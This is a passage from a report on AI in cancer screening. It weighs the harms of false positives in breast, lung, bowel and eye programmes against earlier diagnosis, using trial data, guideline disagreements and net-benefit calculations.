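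Nobody filled in the questionnaire before being screened, so some of the women with false positives might have been more anxious to begin with. But some recalled women refused to take part because they were too frightened, which would make the study understate the harm.

In Britain, lasting distress after a false positive seems to depend on which follow-up tests a woman has. *Psychological consequences of false-positive screening mammograms in the UK*, a systematic review, compared women with false positives and women with normal results three years after screening. Women who needed only another mammogram were 1.28 times as likely to be distressed, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratio was 1.80 after a fine-needle aspiration, 2.07 after a biopsy, and 1.82 for women asked to come back early. In a Swedish cohort, anxiety and poor sleep lasted a year for some women, according to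 ecancer's *High proportion of women experience anxiety following false-positive screening mammography* (2015).

Tosteson and colleagues reached a more comforting result. They telephoned 1,028 women from the DMIST trial, about half with a false positive and half with a normal result, shortly after screening and again a year later. They measured general anxiety with six questions, on a scale from 20 to 80. Women with a false positive averaged 35.2 at the first call, compared with 32.7 for the others. A year later there was no significant difference.

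They also used the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that converts a person's health into a single number, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death. Both groups averaged 0.90 at both calls. Economists use this number, called health utility, to compare treatments, so a false positive that leaves it unchanged has no effect on such a comparison.

The average difference of 2.5 points in anxiety could mean that every woman was slightly more anxious, or that one in five was 12.5 points more anxious, a large increase, and the rest no more anxious at all. Other answers suggest that the effect was uneven. Of the women who described their follow-up care, 17% had felt no anxiety about it, 19% had felt a lot and 5% had felt extreme anxiety. Nearly half of the women with false positives had already received the all-clear before the first call, so the study partly missed the period when distress is greatest.

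### Why the questionnaires disagree

The Danish and American findings differ largely because the researchers asked different questions. A woman can sleep well, work normally and enjoy her life, yet feel intense fear whenever she finds a lump or receives a letter from the screening service. A questionnaire about breast cancer will detect that fear much better than one about general anxiety.

Salz, Richman and Brewer (2010), in *Meta-analyses of the effect of false-positive mammograms*, pooled 17 studies with 20,781 women, all measured at least a month after the all-clear. Women with a false positive differed from women with a normal result on all eight outcomes specific to breast cancer. On six general outcomes, such as depression and overall distress, they differed only in anxiety, and only just. The correlation between having had a false positive and anxiety was 0.22 for anxiety about breast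 cancer and 0.03 for general anxiety. Squaring these figures shows that having had a false positive is associated with about 5% of the variation between women in anxiety about breast cancer and 0.1% of the variation in general anxiety.

Researchers have tested general questionnaires widely, and some can detect serious mental illness. They detect little distress after a false positive, which is good evidence that false positives rarely cause lasting depression. They also let a programme compare this harm with others, which it needs to do if it has to choose between more screening and more hip operations.

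The EQ-5D can miss real distress because it has only one question on anxiety and depression together, with three possible answers: none, moderate or extreme. A woman who is a little anxious before the recall and quite anxious after it may give the same answer both times. In the DMIST study, 55% of the women had the highest possible score at the first call, including women with a recent false positive. The spread of the scores also implies that the study could have missed an average loss of up to about 0.02.

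Specific questionnaires can err in the other direction. Of the 28 specific measures that Salz and colleagues found, researchers had written 19 for their own study, typically with only one item. Some of the eight outcomes are also not obviously harms. Women with a false positive examined their own breasts more often. They also thought more highly of mammography, which many doctors would welcome.

The research has not become much more consistent since. *Emotion constructs and outcome measures following false positive breast screening test results* (2024), a systematic review of 47 articles, found 22 standardised general questionnaires but only three specific ones, and 20 of the articles used unstandardised scales. Researchers often measured depression but almost never gave a reason for doing so.

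The two kinds of evidence are reasonably consistent. A recall badly frightens many women for a few weeks and then leaves a minority with a milder worry about breast cancer, but it doesn't make them generally ill. Gram and colleagues found that 29% of women with a false positive were anxious about breast cancer eighteen months after screening, compared with 13% of the others. The difference, about one woman in six, gives some idea of the size of that minority. Seven of the 126 women with a false positive, or about 5%, called it the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Most looked back on it as one of many minor stresses.

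### Coming back for the next screen

If a false alarm puts a woman off screening, a later cancer may go undetected until it causes symptoms. The largest American study, *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, Abraham and colleagues, 2024), followed 1.05 million women after 3.5 million mammograms and checked whether each had another screening mammogram within 9 to 30 months.

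| Result of the mammogram | Returned for screening |
|---|---|
| Normal | 77% |
| False positive, more imaging only | 75% |
| False positive, biopsy recommended | 67% |
| False positive, short-interval follow-up recommended | 61% |

Winstead reports that the researchers had expected biopsy to put off the most women. Short-interval follow-up may have put off more because it leaves women waiting months for an answer, while a biopsy gives one within days. Among women told to have short-interval follow-up after two screens in a row, only 56% came back. Return rates fell most among Asian and Hispanic women, by 20 to 25 percentage points after a recommendation for short-interval follow-up.

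Some of these women may still have had mammograms. A woman under follow-up has diagnostic mammograms, which don't count as screening, and may see no reason to book a screening mammogram as well. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, a Dutch study of 13,597 women, reports that 81.2% returned to the programme after a false positive. The figure rises to 91.3% when women who had mammograms at a hospital instead are included.

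False positives seem to put very few women off returning when a programme sends every woman her next invitation. In Stockholm, 84.6% of women with a false positive attended the next screen, compared with 86.5% of women without one. The British review found that women with a false positive were about 3% less likely to return. *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* (Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues, 2021) found that 80.2% returned in Bologna, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether false positives affected attendance.

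The United States differs from Stockholm less than it first appears. American women who needed only more images were 1.9 percentage points less likely to return for screening, the same drop as for all false positives in Stockholm. The large drops among American women followed biopsies and short-interval follow-up. Invitations probably help bring women back, but sparing them months of uncertainty may help as much.

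A rough estimate suggests that the loss is small in a programme with invitations. If 500 more women had false positives and attendance fell by 1.9 points, about ten of them would miss their next screen. Screening in England finds nine cancers per 1,000 women, so there is about a one in ten chance that the screen would have caught a cancer in one of those ten. Even if their risk were double the average, the loss would be small compared with the 50 extra cancers that such a service might find with a model as good as the one in PRAIM. If attendance fell by 16 points, as it did after short-interval follow-up in America, 80 women would miss their next screen, and the expected number of cancers missed would be about one.

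*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, among women with a false positive, those who did not return to screening had three times the odds of an interval cancer compared with those who did. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because a cancer in a woman who skips screening can come to light only through symptoms, whereas the next mammogram may catch it in a woman who attends.

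In the Dutch study, the odds of a woman returning after a false alarm were 41% lower if it came at her first screen than if it came later. First screens also produce the most recalls, and a woman who drops out at 50 may lose two decades of screening. A good model could reduce this harm. Among first-time attenders, the Google model that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged far fewer women than the first human reader did. If arbitration preserved some of that difference, fewer of these women would receive false alarms.

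Older American research found the reverse. Salz and colleagues cite an earlier review in which American women were more likely to return after a false positive, Canadian women were less likely to, and European women were neither more nor less likely to. The later American cohort deserves more weight because it is very large and separates women by the tests they needed, although it too could miss women who went to a clinic outside the study.

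### Money and time

In England the NHS does not charge a woman for her assessment, and the programme pays for the staff, scans and laboratory. But she may lose a day's pay or have to find someone to look after a child or parent. In the United States she may also be charged, and the amount depends on her insurance. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) lists out-of-pocket expenses among the harms.

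A payer can estimate its bill by multiplying the share of women who have each test (from the table above) by the local price. The result is a minimum, since some women have the same test more than once. Biopsies matter most because each one needs a radiologist, a pathologist and usually a second conversation with the woman.

The two systems also differ in who has a reason to do this calculation. A tax-funded programme that buys a model will also pay for the extra recalls, so it has an incentive to count them. An American imaging centre usually earns a fee for each follow-up test, which insurers and patients pay. If the centre's model produces more false alarms, the centre may make money from them, so it could neglect to count them without acting in bad faith.

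### A higher risk after the all-clear

Women with a false positive remain at higher risk of breast cancer for years. Mao and colleagues used the Stockholm records to track where and when later cancers appeared, counting from each woman's next scheduled screen. The risk in the breast that had caused the recall was 2.6 times that of other women in the first two years, then fell steadily to 1.5 times after ten years. The risk in the opposite breast was hardly raised for the first two years, then stayed at about 1.4 times.

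This pattern fits both explanations given earlier: cancers missed at assessment and a lasting general risk. Women who had needed a biopsy had a somewhat higher risk than those who hadn't.

Breast density may matter as well. Dense tissue is hard to read, so radiologists recall many women with dense breasts only because they can't see clearly. Suspicious areas stand out in fatty breasts, where a false positive was linked to 4.7 times the breast cancer risk of similar women with normal results, compared with 1.6 times in dense breasts. The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on only 175 cancers. *Choice of Assessment and Subsequent Risk of Breast Cancer* cites an earlier Spanish study that found a risk nine times as high in women who had two false positives with different features.

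Women with a false positive were also more likely to die of breast cancer. During follow-up, 191 of the 45,213 (0.42%) died of it, compared with 0.23% of the others. This was because more of them developed the disease, not because of the recall. Once diagnosed, they survived about as well as other patients. However, their tumours tended to be larger at diagnosis, which Mao and colleagues think could be partly because some of the women had stayed away from screening.

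The word "false" is accurate because the woman had no cancer that assessment could find, but it would mislead her if she took it to mean that the result was unrelated to her future risk. Of 100 women with a false positive, 11 will develop breast cancer within 20 years, compared with an expected seven, and 89 will not. The worry that specific questionnaires detect is therefore not entirely misplaced.

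Clinics have to decide whether to explain this. A woman who knows may report a new lump sooner and keep attending. She may also worry more, and unless the programme offers her something extra, all she can do with the information is watch for changes and attend her screenings. Telling her seems right, since the risk is hers, but the explanation should include the 89.

### What women say they would accept

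Defenders of sensitive screening often argue that women would rather have a false alarm than a missed cancer, and some evidence supports this. Gram and colleagues interviewed women who had had a false positive, and 98% said they would attend again. In the DMIST study, 94% of women planned another mammogram within two years, whether or not they had had a false positive. Those who had were more likely to say that the past year had made them keener on screening (26%, compared with 14% of those who had not).

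But the same women also wanted fewer false alarms. When Tosteson and colleagues asked them to choose between a new mammogram with fewer false positives and one that squeezed the breast less, about 81% chose fewer false positives. Most would travel for up to four hours for a test that found as many cancers with half the false alarms, though only about one in ten would travel far enough to need an overnight stay. These answers varied with how anxious a woman expected a future false positive to make her, but not with whether she had already had one.

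None of these questions asked how many false alarms women would accept for one more cancer found early, which is the choice a more sensitive model presents. The imaginary tests all found the same number of cancers. A woman's answer might well depend on the number of false alarms for each extra cancer, which was 25 in the worked example at the start of this report and less than one in the MASAI trial. She could sensibly accept one and refuse the other. She might also want to know whether the extra cancer would have been fatal.

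The people who answered were also keener on screening than average. The DMIST women had volunteered for a screening trial, and nobody in that study had been diagnosed with cancer. Women's stated intentions do not reliably predict what they do. Intentions to return hardly differed between the groups in DMIST, yet in the much larger American cohort, women who had needed a biopsy were ten percentage points less likely to come back.

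A programme could get a more useful answer by showing women of screening age its own figures for extra recalls, biopsies and cancers found earlier, along with what is known about lives saved, and asking for their view. Even a clear majority in favour would settle only part of the question, because the women with symptoms who wait longer for the same clinic would not have been asked.

### When software raises the alarm

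Radiologists recalled the women in the Danish and DMIST studies years before current AI models existed, so those studies can't show whether it matters to a woman that software flagged her mammogram. In most arrangements tested so far, a person still decides whether to recall her, and the recall letter need not mention software.

The GEMINI arrangement is a harder case, because the model prompted recalls after two human readers had passed the mammograms. A woman who learned this might worry less because two experts had seen nothing wrong, or she might find a later all-clear harder to believe, since people had apparently missed something already.

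A service could find out which reaction is more common by randomising the wording of its recall letters. Half the women would read that software had helped to select them, and half would get the usual text. The service could then compare the two groups' distress using Brodersen and Siersma's questionnaire, given at the clinic and again after one and six months, and check the programme's records to see who came back.

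## How the costs differ in lung, bowel and eye screening

A false positive in breast screening usually leads to a clinic visit and some anxious weeks for the woman. Lung, bowel and eye programmes use different follow-up tests, so the same false-positive rate can result in much more or much less harm.

Suppose each programme screens 10,000 people and wrongly flags 500. The lung programme asks most of its 500 to come back for another scan in a few months, and a few go on to have a biopsy. The bowel programme offers all 500 a colonoscopy, in which a specialist passes a camera through the large bowel. In the eye programme, a trained grader looks again at the 500 sets of photographs, and most of the people photographed never hear about it.

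### Nodules on lung scans

Lung screening offers people at high risk, mainly smokers and former smokers, a low-dose CT scan, which is a detailed three-dimensional X-ray. The scans often show nodules, small spots that are usually harmless. Doctors repeat the scan to see whether a small nodule grows. If it does, or if the first scan shows a large nodule, the patient may need a biopsy or an operation. A needle biopsy is riskier in the lung than in the breast because it can let air escape and collapse part of the lung.

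The number of false positives depends heavily on the rule for calling a scan positive. In the National Lung Screening Trial, an early American study, a scan was positive if it showed any nodule at least 4 mm across. *A multi-view CNN model to predict resolving of new lung nodules* gives the trial's false-positive rate as about 23% over three rounds. European trials such as the Dutch-Belgian NELSON study measured each nodule's volume instead. *ESR Essentials*, practice advice from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes volume as more accurate and reproducible than diameter for solid nodules, though it is less well tested for partly solid ones.

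Volume helps because a small change in width is a large change in size. Doctors express growth as the volume doubling time:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln(second volume ÷ first volume)

NELSON counted a nodule as growing only if its volume had risen by at least 25%, and treated a growing nodule as suspicious if its volume doubling time was under 400 days. Suppose a round nodule grows from 100 to 130 cubic millimetres in 90 days. Its volume has risen by 30% and its doubling time is about 238 days, so it meets both conditions. Its diameter has grown only from 5.8 to 6.3 mm, and a radiologist measuring by hand could easily miss a change that small or record one that had not happened.

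British programmes that track growth report far fewer false positives. *Large-Scale UK Lung Cancer Screening Shows High Early Detection Rate* (Awesome Capital, 2025) gives a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a sensitivity of 97.0% at 12 months for one large study. *Screening Benefits and Harms* (Palmer, Chalmers and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 4,198 people who had a first scan in south-west England. Eighty had lung cancer. Another 50 (1.2%) were investigated after an abnormal scan but not diagnosed with lung cancer, and four of them had surgery for a benign condition, which is about ten unnecessary operations per 10,000 people scanned.

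Part of the fall from 23% comes from a change in what programmes count. The 1.2% figure seems to leave out people who only had repeat scans, although they still had to wait months to learn whether a nodule was growing. Those scans also helped detect cancer. Doctors referred 28 of the 80 people with cancer only after a nodule had grown under surveillance.

Models could increase or reduce this work, depending on their task. Software that searches for nodules tends to add false marks. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a test on 102 routine hospital scans in which two commercial systems made 5.3 to 8.0 false marks per scan, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 for radiologists, and found fewer of the real nodules. These scans used thicker slices than screening scans usually do, so the software may compare better with radiologists in screening.

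Clearing normal scans looks more promising. *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study* (2025) tested a model as first reader on scans from a British trial, with radiologists reading only the scans it did not clear. This could have cut their reading by up to 79%. The model detected all 31 cancers from the first round but classed one as negative because the nodule was below the 100-cubic-millimetre threshold.

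The size rule would have cleared a patient who had lung cancer. The paper's conclusion that this use of AI does not lead to missed lung cancers is true only of the software's ability to see nodules. With only 31 cancers, the true share missed because of the size rule could be as high as one in six. When *ESR Essentials* appeared, more than ten products had European approval as aids to a radiologist, which is a smaller step than letting software clear scans alone.

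One worry about this arrangement was that harmless nodules beside the folds between the lung's lobes would send too many scans back to radiologists. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (2026) found that these nodules added little work, although other kinds of false positive remained.

Models may also help doctors decide which nodules need follow-up. In *AI performance for nodule volume doubling time* (2026), software was better than human readers at identifying rapid growth early in nodules that proved to be cancer. Another model, which estimates cancer risk from a nodule's appearance, produced significantly fewer false positives than an established risk calculator, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Lung cancer screening*. Many repeat scans could be avoidable, since about 55% of the nodules that appeared between rounds in NELSON later vanished and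 only 4% were cancer.

None of this shows that patients do better. According to a European Lung Foundation summary (2026), a review of commercial products found a lack of research on how they affect patients' outcomes or costs, and advised caution and close monitoring.

The scarce resources in lung screening are radiologists, scanner time and the specialists who investigate suspicious nodules. In a pilot at six European hospitals, software flagged nodules and a dedicated clinic tracked the patients. McNulty (2026), in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*, reports that 1.6% of flagged patients had early lung cancer, so the clinic had to track about 60 people for each patient with early cancer. Drawing on the NHS lung programme, Hare and colleagues recommend planning technology and staffing together instead of buying them separately, according to EMJ's *NHS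 Lung Cancer Screening Scales Imaging Nationwide*.

Better follow-up tests would also change the workload and harm that false positives cause. A London hospital trust has done about 300 lung biopsies with a robot, and 215 of the patients went on to cancer treatment, according to Health Tech World's *NHS launches ‘trailblazing’ AI and robotics lung cancer trial*. For some people, a half-hour biopsy could replace weeks of repeat scans. But doctors might also biopsy nodules that they would once have watched, and a larger share of false positives would then lead to a needle biopsy.

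### A stool test set to fit the clinics

Bowel screening in England starts with a kit that people aged 50 to 74 use at home every two years. A laboratory measures the blood in a stool sample, and anyone whose result is above a threshold is offered further tests, usually a colonoscopy. The patient takes strong laxatives the day before and may have sedation. The procedure occasionally causes bleeding and, very rarely, a tear in the bowel.

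The stool test involves no AI, but its threshold works like a model's operating point. England originally set it at 120 micrograms of blood per gram of stool, after considering cost-effectiveness and the system's capacity (Abdulrahman and Trengove, *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, 2025). Scotland has always used 80. The UK National Screening Committee recommended a lower threshold in 2018, but England began moving to 80 only in 2026. The change will take until March 2028 so that centres can recruit the staff they need (UK National Screening Committee, *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented*, 2026).

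According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), the lower threshold will mean 35% more colonoscopies and about 600 more cancers found early each year. Newswav's *NHS bowel cancer screening shake-up in a bid to catch cases earlier* puts the increase at about 34,000 procedures. That is about one more cancer found early for every 57 extra colonoscopies. Under the existing threshold, the programme found one cancer for about every 16 people it called for further tests, judging by figures from RCGP Learning (5,320 cancers among 83,112 people). The average yield at the existing threshold is therefore a poor guide to the yield of the extra tests, and the same applies when lowering an AI model's threshold.

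The extra colonoscopies should also find about 2,000 people with high-risk polyps, which are growths that could turn into cancer. But more than 31,000 people a year will have a colonoscopy that finds neither cancer nor a high-risk polyp. That is over 50 people for each extra cancer found, about twice the ratio in the worked breast screening example at the start of the report.

The change is still easy to defend, because removing a polyp can prevent a cancer, which a mammogram cannot do. Modellers at the University of Sheffield predicted that, after 25 years at the lower threshold, there would be 867 fewer bowel cancer deaths a year. The ratio of false positives to cancers found isn't enough to judge the change without some estimate of the value of each finding.

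Programmes can also set different thresholds for different groups. Women tend to have less blood in their samples than men, so a single threshold misses more of their cancers. Sweden uses 40 micrograms for women and 80 for men. Abdulrahman and Trengove report that this has made detection more equal but has also led to more colonoscopies that find nothing.

### Software that looks for polyps

Most work on AI in bowel screening concerns the colonoscopy itself. As the camera moves through the bowel, software draws a box on the monitor around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist, the specialist doing the procedure, decides whether to remove it.

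If the box surrounds a bubble or a fold, the endoscopist looks again and moves on. This costs a few seconds. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), the committee noted that there was very little information on how often this happens, although the limited data did not suggest a problem. (NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.)

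In bowel screening, when AI correctly marks a polyp, it can lead to more work and harm than a false alarm. Many polyps would never become cancer, but endoscopists usually remove the ones they see and often send them to a laboratory. Removing a polyp that would have stayed harmless is a form of overdiagnosis.

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) reports the pooled results of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. An adenoma is a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, and an advanced adenoma is more likely to do so.

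| Result of colonoscopy | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| At least one advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Detection rate for polyps with no cancer potential | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Average inspection time | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

With the software, doctors found an adenoma in about 80 more people per 1,000 colonoscopies, but an advanced growth in only 12 more. Most of the extra adenomas were small. A clinical expert told NICE that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer.

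Skilled endoscopists may gain less from the software. In a trial of 1,373 people, reported in *Late-breaking trials in IBD*, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.7% of patients with the software and 53.9% without it. They found more sessile serrated lesions with it (9.0% against 6.0%). These flat growths are easy to overlook and can also become cancer. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with very experienced examiners, also found no significant increase in adenoma detection. English screening endoscopists need special accreditation, so NICE's experts thought the software might help them less.

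Removing more polyps can also bring people back for more colonoscopies. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* cites pooled trials in which the share of patients recommended for intensive surveillance under American guidelines rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

The size of this effect depends on the surveillance rules. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, most of whom had a positive stool test beforehand. In that group, the share due back in three to five years under American rules was 13.2% with the software and 7.3% without it. Under European rules, the share due back in three years was 22.2% with the software and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

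This is probably because American rules bring people with three or four small adenomas back in three to five years, while European rules do not. The analysis was exploratory and covered one subgroup, but it suggests that a programme could avoid much of the extra surveillance by changing its rules instead of rejecting the software.

### Why the guideline panels disagree

No trial has followed patients long enough to show whether the software prevents cancer, so a research team used a computer to simulate 100,000 people in their sixties over ten years. Bretthauer and colleagues give the results per 10,000 people.

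| Outcome over ten years | Without software | With software | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

If the central estimates are right, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The follow-up estimate is fairly precise, but the intervals for cancers and deaths do not rule out harm from the software.

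Three expert panels considered these estimates and reached different conclusions. In the BMJ guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) made a weak recommendation against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation for use in screening and surveillance, after its panel voted 13 to 6. In *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025), the American Gastroenterological Association's panel made no recommendation either way, citing very low certainty about the critical outcomes, the extra surveillance and the cost.

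The European panel worked from the BMJ panel's evidence, so different data can't explain why they disagreed. Bretthauer and colleagues set out the two positions that panel members voted on. The case in favour puts more weight on a possible reduction in cancer and death, while the case against puts more weight on avoiding repeat colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, which are much more likely to happen. Each position includes a prediction that most well-informed patients would agree with it.

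At most one of those predictions can be right, and neither panel had good evidence for its own. The BMJ panel found no studies of what patients think about this software, so both panels inferred patients' preferences. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing patients the figures in the table and asking them to choose. The BMJ panel included three patient partners, while the European panel consisted of endoscopy experts, who may be more inclined to value finding polyps. This difference might have influenced the votes, but the published reasoning doesn't show that it did.

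The disagreement is about facts as well as values. The simulation relies on earlier research in which patients were less likely to develop cancer later if their endoscopist found more adenomas. NICE's experts pointed out that those endoscopists probably had better technique and saw more of the bowel. Software can't reveal a polyp that the camera never passes, and many of the extra polyps it finds are tiny. If the experts are right, the estimate of 11 cancers prevented per 10,000 people is too high. Other modellers have been even more optimistic. One American simulation, also cited in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, predicted 7,194 fewer cancers a year and savings of $290 million.

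In March 2026, NICE allowed the NHS to use six products for four years while the companies collect evidence on polyp size, later cancers and changes in patients' care. Its economic model estimated that each product had about a 50% chance of being cost-effective. That estimate looks generous because the model did not fully account for the extra surveillance, a gap the committee recognised.

The omission matters because follow-up patients need the same endoscopy rooms as people with a positive stool test. Once the lower threshold is in place, English screening will involve roughly 131,000 colonoscopies a year. If the simulation applied to all of them, about 8,300 more of each year's patients would need follow-up over the next decade. English surveillance rules may make that number smaller, but a programme still recruiting staff for the new threshold should know the number before it adds the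 software.

### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. The British programme invites people with diabetes aged 12 and over. Staff photograph their eyes, and trained graders assess the pictures in several stages, as Vasileiou, Wakefield and colleagues describe in *Ethical implications of the use of AI-based technologies for medical image classification*.

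In eye screening, software could grade the photographs first and pass suspicious ones to human graders. A false positive would then usually take a grader a few minutes to check. If the grader also found the photograph suspicious, the patient might have a hospital eye appointment, with drops that blur the vision for a few hours. An unnecessary visit is inconvenient and worrying, but the examination is much less invasive than a colonoscopy or a lung biopsy.

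*The case for scaling AI in screening for disease* (Rudnicka, 2025) describes an evaluation of commercial systems on more than a million NHS retinal images. The software detected sight-threatening disease with 96–99% accuracy and took seconds where people take minutes. To estimate workload, a programme also needs to know how many healthy eyes a system flags and how many photographs it cannot grade. The NHS programme has more than two million screening visits a year, so each extra percentage point of visits with a false alarm or an ungradable photograph would give people about 20,000 more cases to review.

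Counts of false positives in eye screening can easily miss the photographs that the software can't grade. A cataract, a small pupil or a blink can spoil a picture, and the safe response is to refer the person. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 people have no sight-threatening disease, and the software can't grade 5% of their photographs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A study that excluded the ungradable photographs would report a false-positive rate of 10%, but the programme would have to deal with about 485 ungradable cases and 920 false flags, which together make up 14.5% of the people without the disease.

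Graders spending two minutes on each of these 1,405 cases would need about 47 hours. A service that had no graders and sent everyone to a 15-minute hospital appointment would need about 350 hours of clinic time. The same software would therefore create far more work when used in a remote surgery with only a camera than in a programme with trained staff.

Human graders couldn't grade some of the ungradable photographs either, and those patients would need an examination anyway. A fair count of the extra visits caused by the software includes only the photographs that it alone rejects. Programmes should report this count by age, since older people are more likely to have cataracts and could end up with most of the extra visits.

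Graders and hospital appointments are scarce in eye screening, and the software may free more grading time than its errors use up. Rudnicka adds that local computer systems must upload images and return results reliably. Otherwise, staff would spend some of the saved time moving files.

### How easily a programme could change its mind

A programme can switch off any of these models in a day, but undoing the effects may take years. The effects are easiest to reverse in eye screening, because the photographs remain on file and people can grade them again if the programme has kept enough graders. Lung scans also remain on file, but a service that had given up most of its human reading would struggle to restore it quickly. Patients already under surveillance would still need their repeat scans, and switching off the model would not reverse any operations already done.

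If AI software is withdrawn from bowel screening, endoscopists who have relied on it may have become worse at finding polyps unaided. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a Norwegian trial designed to test this, in which each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using the software, 100 with it and 100 after its removal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence so far as inconsistent: one observational study suggested that unaided detection fell, while a prospective trial found no change in skill. Patients who are under surveillance because the software found extra polyps may remain so for years after it is withdrawn.

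Contracts can also make a decision hard to reverse. NICE warns hospitals that its advice may change after four years and tells them to allow for this when negotiating contract length.

| | Lung | Bowel | Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual follow-up test | Repeat CT scan, sometimes a biopsy | Colonoscopy after a positive stool test | Human re-grade, sometimes a clinic visit |
| Harm per false positive | Months of waiting for many; biopsy or surgery for a few | Laxatives and an invasive test; removal of harmless polyps and more colonoscopies | Usually none; sometimes an unnecessary appointment |
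| Scarce resource | Radiologists, scanners and chest specialists | Endoscopists and endoscopy rooms | Graders and hospital eye appointments |
| What models change | Clear normal scans, find nodules and measure growth | Find more polyps, mostly small ones | Do the first stage of grading |
| Ease of reversal | Moderate: scans remain on file, but surveillance continues and surgery is permanent | Moderate: the software is easy to remove, but surveillance continues and skills may have declined | High, if the programme keeps its graders |

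## How false positives are weighed against earlier diagnosis

The expert panels that disagreed about polyp software had the same evidence but weighed its benefits and harms differently. Anyone who chooses a model's operating point makes the same kind of judgement, implicitly deciding how many false positives to accept for each cancer found. A programme that accepts the supplier's default setting also accepts the ratio it implies, even if nobody has worked it out.

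In the worked example at the start of the report, the more sensitive model raised about 25 false flags for each extra cancer it found. A programme choosing between the two models is implicitly deciding whether finding one more cancer is worth that many false flags.

### Net benefit

Suppose that recalling a woman with cancer does an amount of good B, and recalling a woman without cancer does an amount of harm H. If her chance of having cancer is q, recalling her does more good than harm on average when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × H. At some probability p the two sides are equal, and one would only just choose to recall her. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out, in a derivation from profit and loss, it follows that:

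H ÷ B = p ÷ (1 − p)

Choosing how likely cancer must be before a recall is worthwhile therefore also sets the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold p of 10%, the ratio is 1 to 9, so nine false-positive recalls cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this relationship to compare prediction models. If a test produces TP true positives and FP false positives among n people, then:

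net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is the number of true positives per person tested, after a deduction for false positives. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare the calculation to that of a wine importer who buys in euros, sells in dollars and needs an exchange rate to work out the profit. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of p, for readers who don't agree on a single value.

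The value of p is a judgement about consequences, and people should settle on a reasonable range before they see how a model performs. p is also different from the model's score. A score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of cancer only if about a tenth of the women with that score turn out to have it.

Net benefit counts every cancer equally, including any that would never have harmed the woman, so doubts about whether early detection helps have to be reflected in the choice of p. Vickers and colleagues point out that p should be lower when treatment is more effective. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks many of the extra cancers are harmless should use a higher p.

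One way to find a value for p is to look at what doctors already do, which *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes as relatively straightforward. About 6% of patients on urgent NHS referrals have cancer. Some of these patients must be at lower risk than the average, so doctors who refer them are using a p below 6%. But existing practice may reflect habit or the number of available appointments as much as a considered view of the harm.

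### One more cancer in Aberdeen

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen illustrates this trade-off with real recalls. A commercial model called Mia rechecked mammograms that two readers had passed. The team ran this extra check at a sensitive setting and later worked out what a stricter setting would have found.

| Added read | Extra reviews | Extra recalls | Cancers found | False-positive recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
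| Sensitive setting | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 44 |
| Stricter setting | 896 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Difference | 449 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that 20% of the women recalled after the added read had cancer, close to the 21.9% in the centre's routine screening. That average makes the sensitive setting look better than it is, because only one of the ten women whom that setting alone would have recalled had cancer. Finding that one extra cancer would have required 449 more reviews and nine more false-positive recalls.

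The next table gives the net benefit of each setting, multiplied by the number of women to express it as a number of cancers. Leaving out the added read has a net benefit of zero.

| p | False positives that cancel one cancer | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| 5% | 19 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

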